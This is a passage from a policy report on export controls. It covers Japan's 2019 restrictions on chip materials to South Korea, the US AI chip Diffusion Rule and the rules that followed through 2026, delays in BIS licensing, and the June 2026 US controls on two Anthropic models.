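| EUV photoresist | August 7, 2019 | About 30–40 days |
| Hydrogen fluoride gas | By August 29, 2019 | About 50–90 days |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Late September 2019 | About 15 days |
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride | November 2019 | Still under review on November 1 |

These times come from only a few cases. Polyimide was approved last among the first three because nobody applied until mid-September. According to The Japan Times (2019), South Korean media reported that Samsung was the buyer of the hydrogen fluoride gas and that the application dated from around July 4, so the review took about eight weeks.

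Approval took longest for liquid hydrogen fluoride, with none granted 120 days after the rules took effect. METI asked for the kind of documents it required for countries under UN arms embargoes, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. CISTEC attributed the caution to concerns about retransfer and said later applications would go faster. METI started its review only when it had all the documents, so its review times exclude the weeks an exporter spent collecting them.

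Much of the disruption came from Japan giving only three days' notice. No exporter could get a first license in that time, and even the quickest photoresist approval took about a month. Individual licenses then lasted six months, so exporters could avoid later gaps by applying early for the next one. By comparison, the United States gave South Korean firms 120 days' notice when it withdrew validated end-user status from their plants in China in 2025.

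METI partly reversed course on December 20, 2019, when it gave one company a bulk license to send photoresist to a South Korean customer for up to three years. The ministry cited the two companies' good record and denied any connection with a meeting of the countries' leaders the following week, Dawn reported.

### Delay, substitution and the chip slump

Hydrogen fluoride was the only one of the three materials for which trade clearly collapsed. South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell from $5.29 million in June 2019 to $680,000 in May 2020, according to Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. In 2020 as a whole, imports were 86% below their 2018 level, and they rose 34% in 2021, according to trade figures in Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. They were still about 81% below 2018.

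South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan fell 10.2% in 2019 but reached $328 million in 2020 and $367 million in 2021. Polyimide imports had fallen only slightly by 2022.

The main economic study, Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024), compares Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its exports to other countries. It estimates that the restrictions cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. It finds no clear effect on exports of the other two materials.

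Waiting for licenses can explain the initial fall in hydrogen fluoride exports but not why they stayed low. METI had approved exports of both the gas and the liquid by the end of 2019, yet South Korea's imports from Japan were still very low in May 2020. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports changed little relative to other products, while imports from the United States and Taiwan rose. South Korean companies also began making more hydrogen fluoride. The continuing paperwork may have discouraged some buyers from returning to Japanese suppliers, but imports from Japan began to recover while individual licensing was still in force.

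Demand for memory chips also fell in the second half of 2019. That would have reduced purchases from every supplier, so it cannot explain a shift from Japan to other countries. But the fall in demand makes some of the study's other results harder to interpret. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter. They suggest that companies postponed buying machines because they lacked the materials to run them, but companies also postpone such purchases when demand is weak.

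A shortage of EUV photoresist may not show up in the overall photoresist figures. EUV photoresist made up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity, but it cost $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, compared with an average of $150 for all South Korean photoresist imports from Japan in 2018. At those prices, 1% of the quantity could be about a quarter of the value. Imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the average price per kilogram jumped. This fits press reports that Samsung had started buying EUV photoresist from a Belgian joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the research center IMEC. If those reports are correct, Samsung no longer needed a Japanese license for these purchases, though it still relied partly on a Japanese company.

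In October 2019, South Korea's industry ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production. The direct harm to some Japanese suppliers is easier to see. Stella Chemifa, a leading maker of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, reported an 88% drop in operating profit for the third quarter of 2019. Such harm seems not to have been typical of Japanese export controls. *The impact of the strengthening of export controls on Japanese exports* (Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect on Japan's exports when the government introduced or tightened controls between 2017 and 2021.

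### Japan's reasons and South Korea's charge

METI said that "inappropriate" incidents had occurred, but would not describe them because they concerned individual companies' business. It also said that trust between the two countries had broken down. The Phnom Penh Post reported that regular talks between their export control officials had lapsed after June 2016.

CISTEC, which defended the measures, suggested what the incidents might have been. Japan sent about 36,800 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in 2018, and South Korea sent about 4,000 tons on to China, to provinces where South Korean companies had factories. South Korean officials had licensed these shipments, but CISTEC argued that the companies also needed Japanese permission because the original exports were for use in South Korea. This suggests that Japan had lost control over retransfer, but it is not evidence that anyone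 used the material in weapons.

CISTEC also cited 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods from South Korea since 2015, including chemicals sent to Iran. South Korean authorities had detected these cases themselves, so they are evidence of enforcement as well as of leaks. CISTEC did not show that the goods had come from Japan. In another case, South Korea recorded 39,650 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride going back to Japan, but Japan recorded only 120 kilograms arriving. The South Korean government said companies had returned a defective product. Such returns did not need a South Korean license, which left a possible route for smuggling.

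South Korea believed the real cause was a series of 2018 rulings by its Supreme Court ordering Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work during Japan's colonial rule. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled those claims. In an August 2019 statement, METI said its measures were "certainly not" trade retaliation. But Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and two of his ministers had all mentioned the forced labor dispute when explaining the loss of trust (Kawase 2021, *Potential Conflict between the WTO System and the Security Trade Control System*).

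The onward shipments to China gave Japan a real reason to review hydrogen fluoride exports individually. The case for reviewing the other two materials this way is weaker, since CISTEC's account of possible incidents mentions neither. A general distrust of South Korea's enforcement also would not easily explain why most other listed goods could still move under bulk licenses. CISTEC took this as proof that Japan wanted to limit the harm to trade, but it is equally consistent with an attempt to pressure the chip industry. Security concerns and the labor dispute therefore probably both played a part.

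### The WTO case and the return to the list

South Korea filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on September 11, 2019, about the three materials but not its removal from the list. A week later it downgraded Japan on its own list of preferred destinations. It had also threatened to end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. In November it kept that agreement and paused the WTO case, and Japan agreed to resume talks, according to the Associated Press (2020). South Korea revived the case in June 2020 after finding the talks unproductive, and the WTO set up a panel in July.

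WTO rules generally forbid discrimination between members, but a security exception covers goods traded to supply a military establishment. No panel had yet interpreted that part of the exception. Kawase expected one to ask whether Japan had used it in good faith, in which case the ministers' remarks about forced labor could have counted against Japan. He thought both countries would do better to settle. A strict ruling could have made ordinary export controls hard to defend, while a lenient one could have helped China use such controls for political ends.

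South Korea's WTO case ended without a ruling because relations improved under President Yoon Suk Yeol. South Korea suspended the case on March 6, 2023, ten days before Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo, and withdrew it on March 23, according to The Korea Times' *Korea drops WTO trade complaint against Japan* (2023). The same day, METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) made the three materials eligible for the special general bulk license again, after more than three years and eight months.

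South Korea restored Japan's preferred status on April 24, 2023. Four days later, METI's *Call for Public Comments on the Bill for the Cabinet Order* (2023) reported that South Korea's export controls were as effective as Japan's. South Korea returned to Japan's preferred list on July 21, under METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2023).

METI reached its finding after talks between April 10 and 25, and its announcement did not mention any reform that had fixed the problems of 2019. South Korea may well have improved its controls in the meantime. But METI had eased the rules on the three materials before those talks began, and all of this came soon after the leaders' meeting, so improved political relations probably determined the timing.

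### How South Korea reduced its dependence

In August 2019 the South Korean government named 100 products whose domestic production it wanted to promote and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years. It later expanded the list to 338. By January 2020 the South Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, and later that year Samsung began using domestically made hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

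Four South Korean makers of chip materials roughly tripled their combined investment in machinery and equipment between 2019 and 2020. In 2019, four Japanese suppliers doubled their combined investment in South Korea. Makioka and Zhang call this evidence only suggestive, because it covers few companies and sales of South Korean chip materials were already growing before the dispute.

Replacing Japanese photoresist was harder. South Korea still depended on Japan for about 70% of its supply in March 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. South Korea's loss of trusted status gave chipmakers a reason to diversify, but how far they could depended on whether other suppliers made good enough photoresist.

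The shift to other suppliers worked against METI's stated purpose of knowing where hydrogen fluoride went after it reached South Korea. METI has no authority over what Soulbrain makes, so a South Korean company that sends Soulbrain's product to its factory in China needs permission only from its own government.

Japan's secrecy also gave South Korea little reason to improve its export controls. South Korea did not know which incidents had led Japan to stop trusting it, and it had grounds to suspect that better controls would not be enough while the labor dispute continued, so finding other suppliers was a more dependable remedy. By contrast, when the United States suspended part of Canada's exemption in 1999, Canada knew which gaps in its law concerned the United States and could negotiate to have the exemption restored.

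The two governments tried to prevent a repeat with a memorandum in July 2023. According to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), it provides for regular talks and requires the two sides to meet "without delay" if either discovers a problem. It does not set a minimum notice period before either government withdraws the other's preferred status.

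## Country tiers for AI chips, 2025–2026

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided the world into three groups for buying advanced AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Unlike the computer tiers of the 1990s, it also capped the total computing power most countries could buy. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but BIS dropped enforcement on May 13. A replacement took another 18 months and covers far fewer countries.

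### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then exempted the closest partners. BIS (2025) listed 18: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 countries in Western and Northern Europe. A buyer there only had to sign a one-time statement promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies based outside the group without permission. Both the buyer's headquarters and the chips had to be in the listed countries, so a Polish company building a data center in Germany could not use the exemption.

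The middle group contained most other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the group included Poland, the Baltic states, Greece, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India alongside Yemen. BIS would normally approve licenses for each country until it reached a national limit for 2025–2027, and would then refuse them. The limit could rise by up to 100% if the country's government gave Washington assurances. Each buyer could also receive a small quantity of chips every year without a license, and those chips did not count toward the limit.

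BIS would normally refuse any application for China, Russia, Iran or another country under a US arms embargo, or for a company headquartered in one of them, wherever it operated.

Companies that wanted to build large data centers could apply to become validated end-users, under a new version of the program BIS had created for Chinese buyers in 2007. There were two kinds:

- A universal validated end-user had to be based in the United States or a partner country. One authorization let it build anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
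- A national validated end-user could come from any country that was not embargoed. It needed a separate authorization for each country where it built, with a limit that rose every quarter until 2027.

The rule expressed these limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which adds up the theoretical speed of the chips. CSIS converted them into numbers of Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip:

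| Route | Limit in millions of TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| National limit, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| National limit with full government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| National validated end-user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| National validated end-user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| National validated end-user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

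By 2027, a single approved company could have more than six times as much computing power as its whole country could buy under ordinary licenses.

CSIS also calculated that the national limit would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,200 GB300s. These counts overstate the problem a little, because fewer of the newer chips would be needed to do the same work. But leading AI companies were adding computing power quickly, so a country with a fixed limit would have fallen further behind them each year. The limits on universal validated end-users were percentages, which let the largest American companies expand abroad as they grew.

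### A data center in Poland

Suppose a Polish company wanted to install the equivalent of 60,000 H100s near Warsaw and rent them to Polish ministries and businesses. Before the rule, it could have bought them without a license. Under the rule, it would have needed 35 years to buy that many through small orders. Even if nobody else in Poland bought chips, the national limit would also have been too low for the company's plan unless the Polish government gave assurances and Washington raised the limit.

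The company could have applied to become a national validated end-user, whose limit for late 2025 was high enough. It would have had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, vet its staff, keep windows out of its server rooms, and show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Under one passage of the rule, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government first, while another made eligibility depend on an arrangement between the two governments. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. Even if it had met the same target for national status, the governments had no deadline for reaching an arrangement.

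An American cloud company with universal status could have filled the same building with chips without a separate application for Poland. It would have had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips arrived, which it could have done during construction. To put the equivalent of 60,000 H100s in Poland under the 7% limit, it would have needed at least 857,000 worldwide, so only a very large company could have taken on the whole project.

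CSIS expected many data center owners in the middle tier to rent space to an American company that owned the chips. Data center owners borrow heavily to build, and loan payments can come due while they wait for approval to buy chips themselves. Polish ministries might then have got their computing power on time, but from an American company that was accountable to BIS for how the chips were used.

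### The arguments over the design

According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule was mainly meant to keep the data centers that train the most capable models in the United States and closely allied countries, and to stop adversaries from getting around existing controls. Officials expected the exemptions for partners and small orders to let harmless trade continue.

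According to CSIS, the rule limited whole countries instead of only suspicious buyers because officials cannot follow every chip. They tried instead to reduce the number of spare chips in countries where smugglers might find them. Approved companies could have more chips because they had to report where their chips were. Some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, since they already needed a license for any purchase and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

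This reasoning fits Malaysia much better than Poland. Analysts projected that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 of those megawatts. Renting chips in Malaysia lets a Chinese company use them without smuggling. For Poland and the Baltic states, CSIS could only infer that Washington doubted their enforcement or saw them as diversion risks. The regulation gave no criteria for becoming a partner, and CSIS urged the government to publish some. This made the rule less helpful to allies than License Exception IEC, which specifies exactly what governments must control.

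Chipmakers and cloud companies opposed the rule for commercial reasons. Nvidia said it would manipulate the market and weaken American technological leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put the company over the 7% limit. Allied governments also protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their placement "bitterly".

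CSIS worried more that countries in the middle group would gradually depend less on the United States. China could not yet supply enough good chips to replace Nvidia's, but these countries could build less powerful systems of their own or use freely available Chinese models. Nobody can test this prediction, or the claim that the limits would have reduced smuggling, because BIS never enforced the rule. CSIS also thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule.

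### An unenforced rule that stayed in the regulations

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it.

A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued on May 12, concluded that the rule would remain in effect until Commerce finished the formal steps to rescind it. GAO also found that Commerce's announcement was itself a rule, because it suspended other people's legal obligations, and that Commerce therefore had to submit it to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

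The law firm Pillsbury warned that no legally valid action had excused exporters from complying. A company shipping chips to Poland without a license had little reason to expect a penalty, but it was relying on a press release that a later administration might not honor.

The Diffusion Rule had also moved older controls within the regulations, which caused confusion about whether they still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to confirm that companies based in China still needed licenses for advanced chips at their sites in other countries, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A letter from the Senate Banking Committee argued that non-enforcement had also weakened a separate contract-chipmaker rule, which relied on the worldwide license requirement.

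BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including an unused control on the trained parameters of AI models. It had stopped enforcing the rule 555 days earlier.

### Individual deals and the withdrawn draft

Meanwhile, the administration approved some large exports through separate deals. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reports that Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, received permission in 2025 to supply the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The permissions required a dollar of investment in the United States for each dollar of the deal, so officials had to negotiate every case individually. Some members of Congress objected to the policy itself, and in February 2026 four senators sought a vote to condemn the exports to the Emirates, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin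 Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026).

President Trump had also ordered a program to promote exports of complete AI systems, including chips, models and applications, to allies and partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) says these packages still have to comply with export controls, so the program did not create a trusted-partner tier.

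In late February 2026, Commerce sent other agencies a draft rule on AI chip exports worldwide. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that a government website listed it on February 26 as "AI Action Plan Implementation" and that Commerce withdrew it on March 13. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) also reported the withdrawal and said the draft would have required US approval for exports to any country. A US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft", but neither article gives an official reason for the withdrawal.

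The government never published the text, so its terms come from leaks. BIS would have reviewed exports case by case, according to Bloomberg's report in The Edge Singapore. The conditions depended on the size of the order:

- Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have been in the lowest tier, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.
- For orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring investment in American data centers or security guarantees from the buyer's government, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, which cites a document seen by Reuters.

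Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that close allies would also have had to meet the investment condition. The lowest tier was fairly generous, since 1,000 GB300s have more than twice the computing power that the Diffusion Rule allowed a buyer each year in small orders. The draft would also have spared Poland a national limit. But buyers in Britain, Germany and Japan, whom the Diffusion Rule had exempted, would have needed approval. The draft was therefore more restrictive for the closest allies than the Diffusion Rule, although Commerce called that rule "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" and said it would not return to it.

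### The November 2026 rule

BIS's next rule, which took effect on November 19, was much narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored the license requirements that had applied to certain groups of countries before the Diffusion Rule, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those five countries can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the shipment.

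| | Germany, Japan | Poland, Switzerland | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Exempt | License, up to a national limit | License, up to a national limit |
| Draft of February 2026, withdrawn | Approval required | Approval required | Approval required |
| Rule of November 2026 | No license | No license | License, with an exemption for American-owned buyers |

The table leaves out a condition that applies everywhere. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The Polish company could therefore buy its 60,000 chips without a license, as long as it did not rent more than that amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

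This rule deals with Chinese use of foreign data centers directly, whereas the Diffusion Rule tried to reduce it by limiting how many chips each country could have. The new rule is much easier on European allies, but BIS now depends on data center owners and exporters to identify customers and their owners.

### Why licenses slowed down

Since early 2025, companies that do need licenses have faced a backlog at BIS. The agency told its licensing officers to "hold without action" all new applications filed after February 5, 2025, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. Later that month, the agency hoped that processing would return to normal as political appointees arrived, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported. But in August, officials told Reuters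 that the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up*.

BIS stopped processing new license applications more than three months before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, and it never enforced the rule, so the rule did not cause the delay. The hold was a political decision, since it delayed applications for every destination, ally or adversary.

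Staff losses made the problem worse. BIS lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and it processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also mentions a long government shutdown. But nearly all of the rise in the official average since 2023 had come by 2024, before the hold and the staff losses, so these losses cannot explain most of it. The Senate Banking Committee nevertheless blamed the agency's current leadership for the rise.

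The official average, which covers only completed cases, probably understates the waits in 2025. In the CSIS survey of exporters, a third of respondents reported average waits of more than 300 days. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a US-China Business Council survey of companies that trade with China, found some applications pending for one to two years. Fifty-six percent of the companies said comparable licenses had taken one to three months before this administration. Only 30% thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other agencies that review licenses. These companies may have waited longer than exporters to allies, but their answers suggest that much of the delay arose inside BIS.

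The 76-day average in Transport Topics is still the best figure for chip exports to allies. Tom's Hardware links it to the complexity of the Gulf deals, but the average does not measure how long Gulf buyers waited. There seems to be no public figure for how long any named Gulf project took to get its license after political approval. Nvidia's experience with China shows that this gap can be long. Months after the White House cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there, the company had not sold any, which Tom's Hardware attributed to delays at BIS.

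More licensing officers would shorten the wait for routine cases, but they would not have ended the hold of February 2025 and could do little about a Gulf license that depends on an investment pledge. The Gulf delay arises because officials negotiate each deal separately, and a standard set of conditions would let them approve similar projects without doing so. Exempt buyers avoid all three kinds of delay because they don't have to apply for a license. The November 2026 rule spares most European allies from applying but will add applications from elsewhere. Data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. That gives the agency 90 days to process their applications, and its average review takes 62 days.

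## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. The controls required a license before any foreign person could use either model, with no exemption for allies. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. Two weeks later the department let listed American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it ended the controls.

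Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards, including filters that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing received it. Anthropic started that program in April to help selected organizations find and repair flaws in their own systems. By June it had grown to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026), or about 200, including some in Australia, according to Capital Brief. Anthropic had also just offered Mythos to the European Union, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

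### From June 12 to July 1

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get an individual license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" covers people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

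Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic turned off both models that evening and left its others running. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company in a lawsuit over the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. By comparison, Japan gave exporters three days' notice in 2019.

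Licensing foreign users one at a time was not practical. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million of them were foreign and one in a thousand had needed a separate license, BIS would have received 100,000 applications, more than three times the number it processed in fiscal 2025.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. A third letter, dated June 30, ended the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

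Accounts of who regained which model, and when, do not agree. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, for example, dates the limited return of Mythos 5 to June 30. The letters and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) support this sequence:

| Date | License requirement | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | None | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
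| June 12 | Both models, for all foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Lifted for Mythos 5 for listed organizations | No customers | Listed US organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| June 30 | Lifted for both models | No customers until the next day | The same US organizations |
| July 1 | None | The public, worldwide | The same US organizations |

Foreign partners no longer needed a license for Mythos 5, but they still had to wait for access. Anthropic's announcement says the company was still working with the government to extend the model to other American and international partners. The July 1 update to that announcement states only that access to both models "is now restored", which could wrongly suggest that every earlier user of Mythos 5 had it back.

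As conditions for ending the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also strengthened Fable 5's filters, which now block harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal.

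### Who counted as a trusted partner

Lutnick listed the trusted partners in an annex to the June 26 letter, which neither side seems to have published. The partners were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026).

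No allied government, company or safety institute appears to have been among the selected organizations. Chatham House says all of them were from the United States, and Semafor reported that foreign governments still did not know when they would get access. Nobody outside the talks can check every name without the annex, but no public account mentions an allied member.

Lutnick granted access by organization, regardless of employees' nationality, so a British engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos 5. British power companies had no access, even for their American engineers. The arrangement resembled BIS's validated end-user program but lacked its published entry rules and committee vote on removals. The government announced no criteria or way to apply, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return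 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Semafor reported that US officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. This may help explain why the list was entirely American. The concern would be a reason to vet that company, or others with similar links, but it is a poor reason to exclude every allied cybersecurity agency.

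### How hosted access differs from a shipment

Anthropic keeps its models on servers, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet without getting a copy of the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the technology stays in the United States and only access to its capability crosses the border.

Selling access to a model gives the exporting country much more control after the sale than selling hardware does. If an ally misuses an American radar processor, the United States can refuse to supply spare parts, but the processor may keep working for years. Anthropic cut off every Mythos 5 customer within hours. This control also makes an ally more dependent, because it cannot stockpile access the way an air force stockpiles parts.

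A hosted provider can also see what its customers are doing, which American inspectors could not easily do with the supercomputers exported in the 1990s. Anthropic receives every request and answer, monitors for attacks, and keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The government depends on the company for this monitoring, which, as Reddie notes, makes a private firm with commercial interests the gatekeeper.

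Users of an online model are harder to identify than buyers of hardware. An exporter of radar processors has a purchase order and a delivery address, while a model developer may have only an email address and a payment card, neither of which proves citizenship. Other companies also build products on these models, and the developer may not know who their customers are. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls for establishing users' nationality. Checking about 100 organizations is far easier, which probably explains why Mythos 5 could return before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards.

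Retransfer remains a problem for hosted models too, because a provider can prevent further use by cutting off an account but cannot take back the answers it has already given. A customer can forward a report on a software flaw to anyone, and the provider's logs will show only the original request. A rival laboratory can also send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

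### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this in an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

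The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its fear, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Canada, much as smugglers set up Canadian front companies in the 1990s. That would be a stronger reason to check Canadian customers than to require licenses for all of them.

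In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer addresses the "is informed" letter, but it does not explain why the department could use the emerging-technology power without the interagency and public-notice steps.

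It is also unclear what the department was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most natural fit. A foreign employee who works with them directly does receive technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary customers. The Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on weights had the same limit.
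- The model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter named the models themselves and did not identify any such item.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually restricted, and it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

BIS had told cloud companies for years that remote use is generally not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that its customers produce and send abroad. In 2011 it concluded that such a company does not need licenses for foreign technical staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014, in the opinion closest to Anthropic's case,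 BIS found no export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. BIS still listed all three opinions on its website in 2026. They cover specific questions and do not mention AI models, so they weaken Commerce's position but do not settle the matter.

Under the law, sharing something with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sees only a model's answers has not received the technology behind them. Commerce might reply that distillation lets a customer extract the model's abilities through those answers. But programmers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, and the regulations still don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison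 favors Anthropic, though distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code.

The essay also suggests that the export-control exception for published software might cover Fable 5. This argument is weaker and hard to reconcile with the first, because if customers never receive the model, it is difficult to say that Anthropic has published it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending when the June controls ended. One Senate sponsor said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely. Together with BIS's own opinions, the bill and the sponsor's statement make the government's reading hard to defend for ordinary customers, although a sponsor's opinion does not bind a court and legislators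 sometimes confirm powers an agency already has. The November 2026 chip rule largely avoids the problem because it requires a license for shipping the chips, which is clearly an export.

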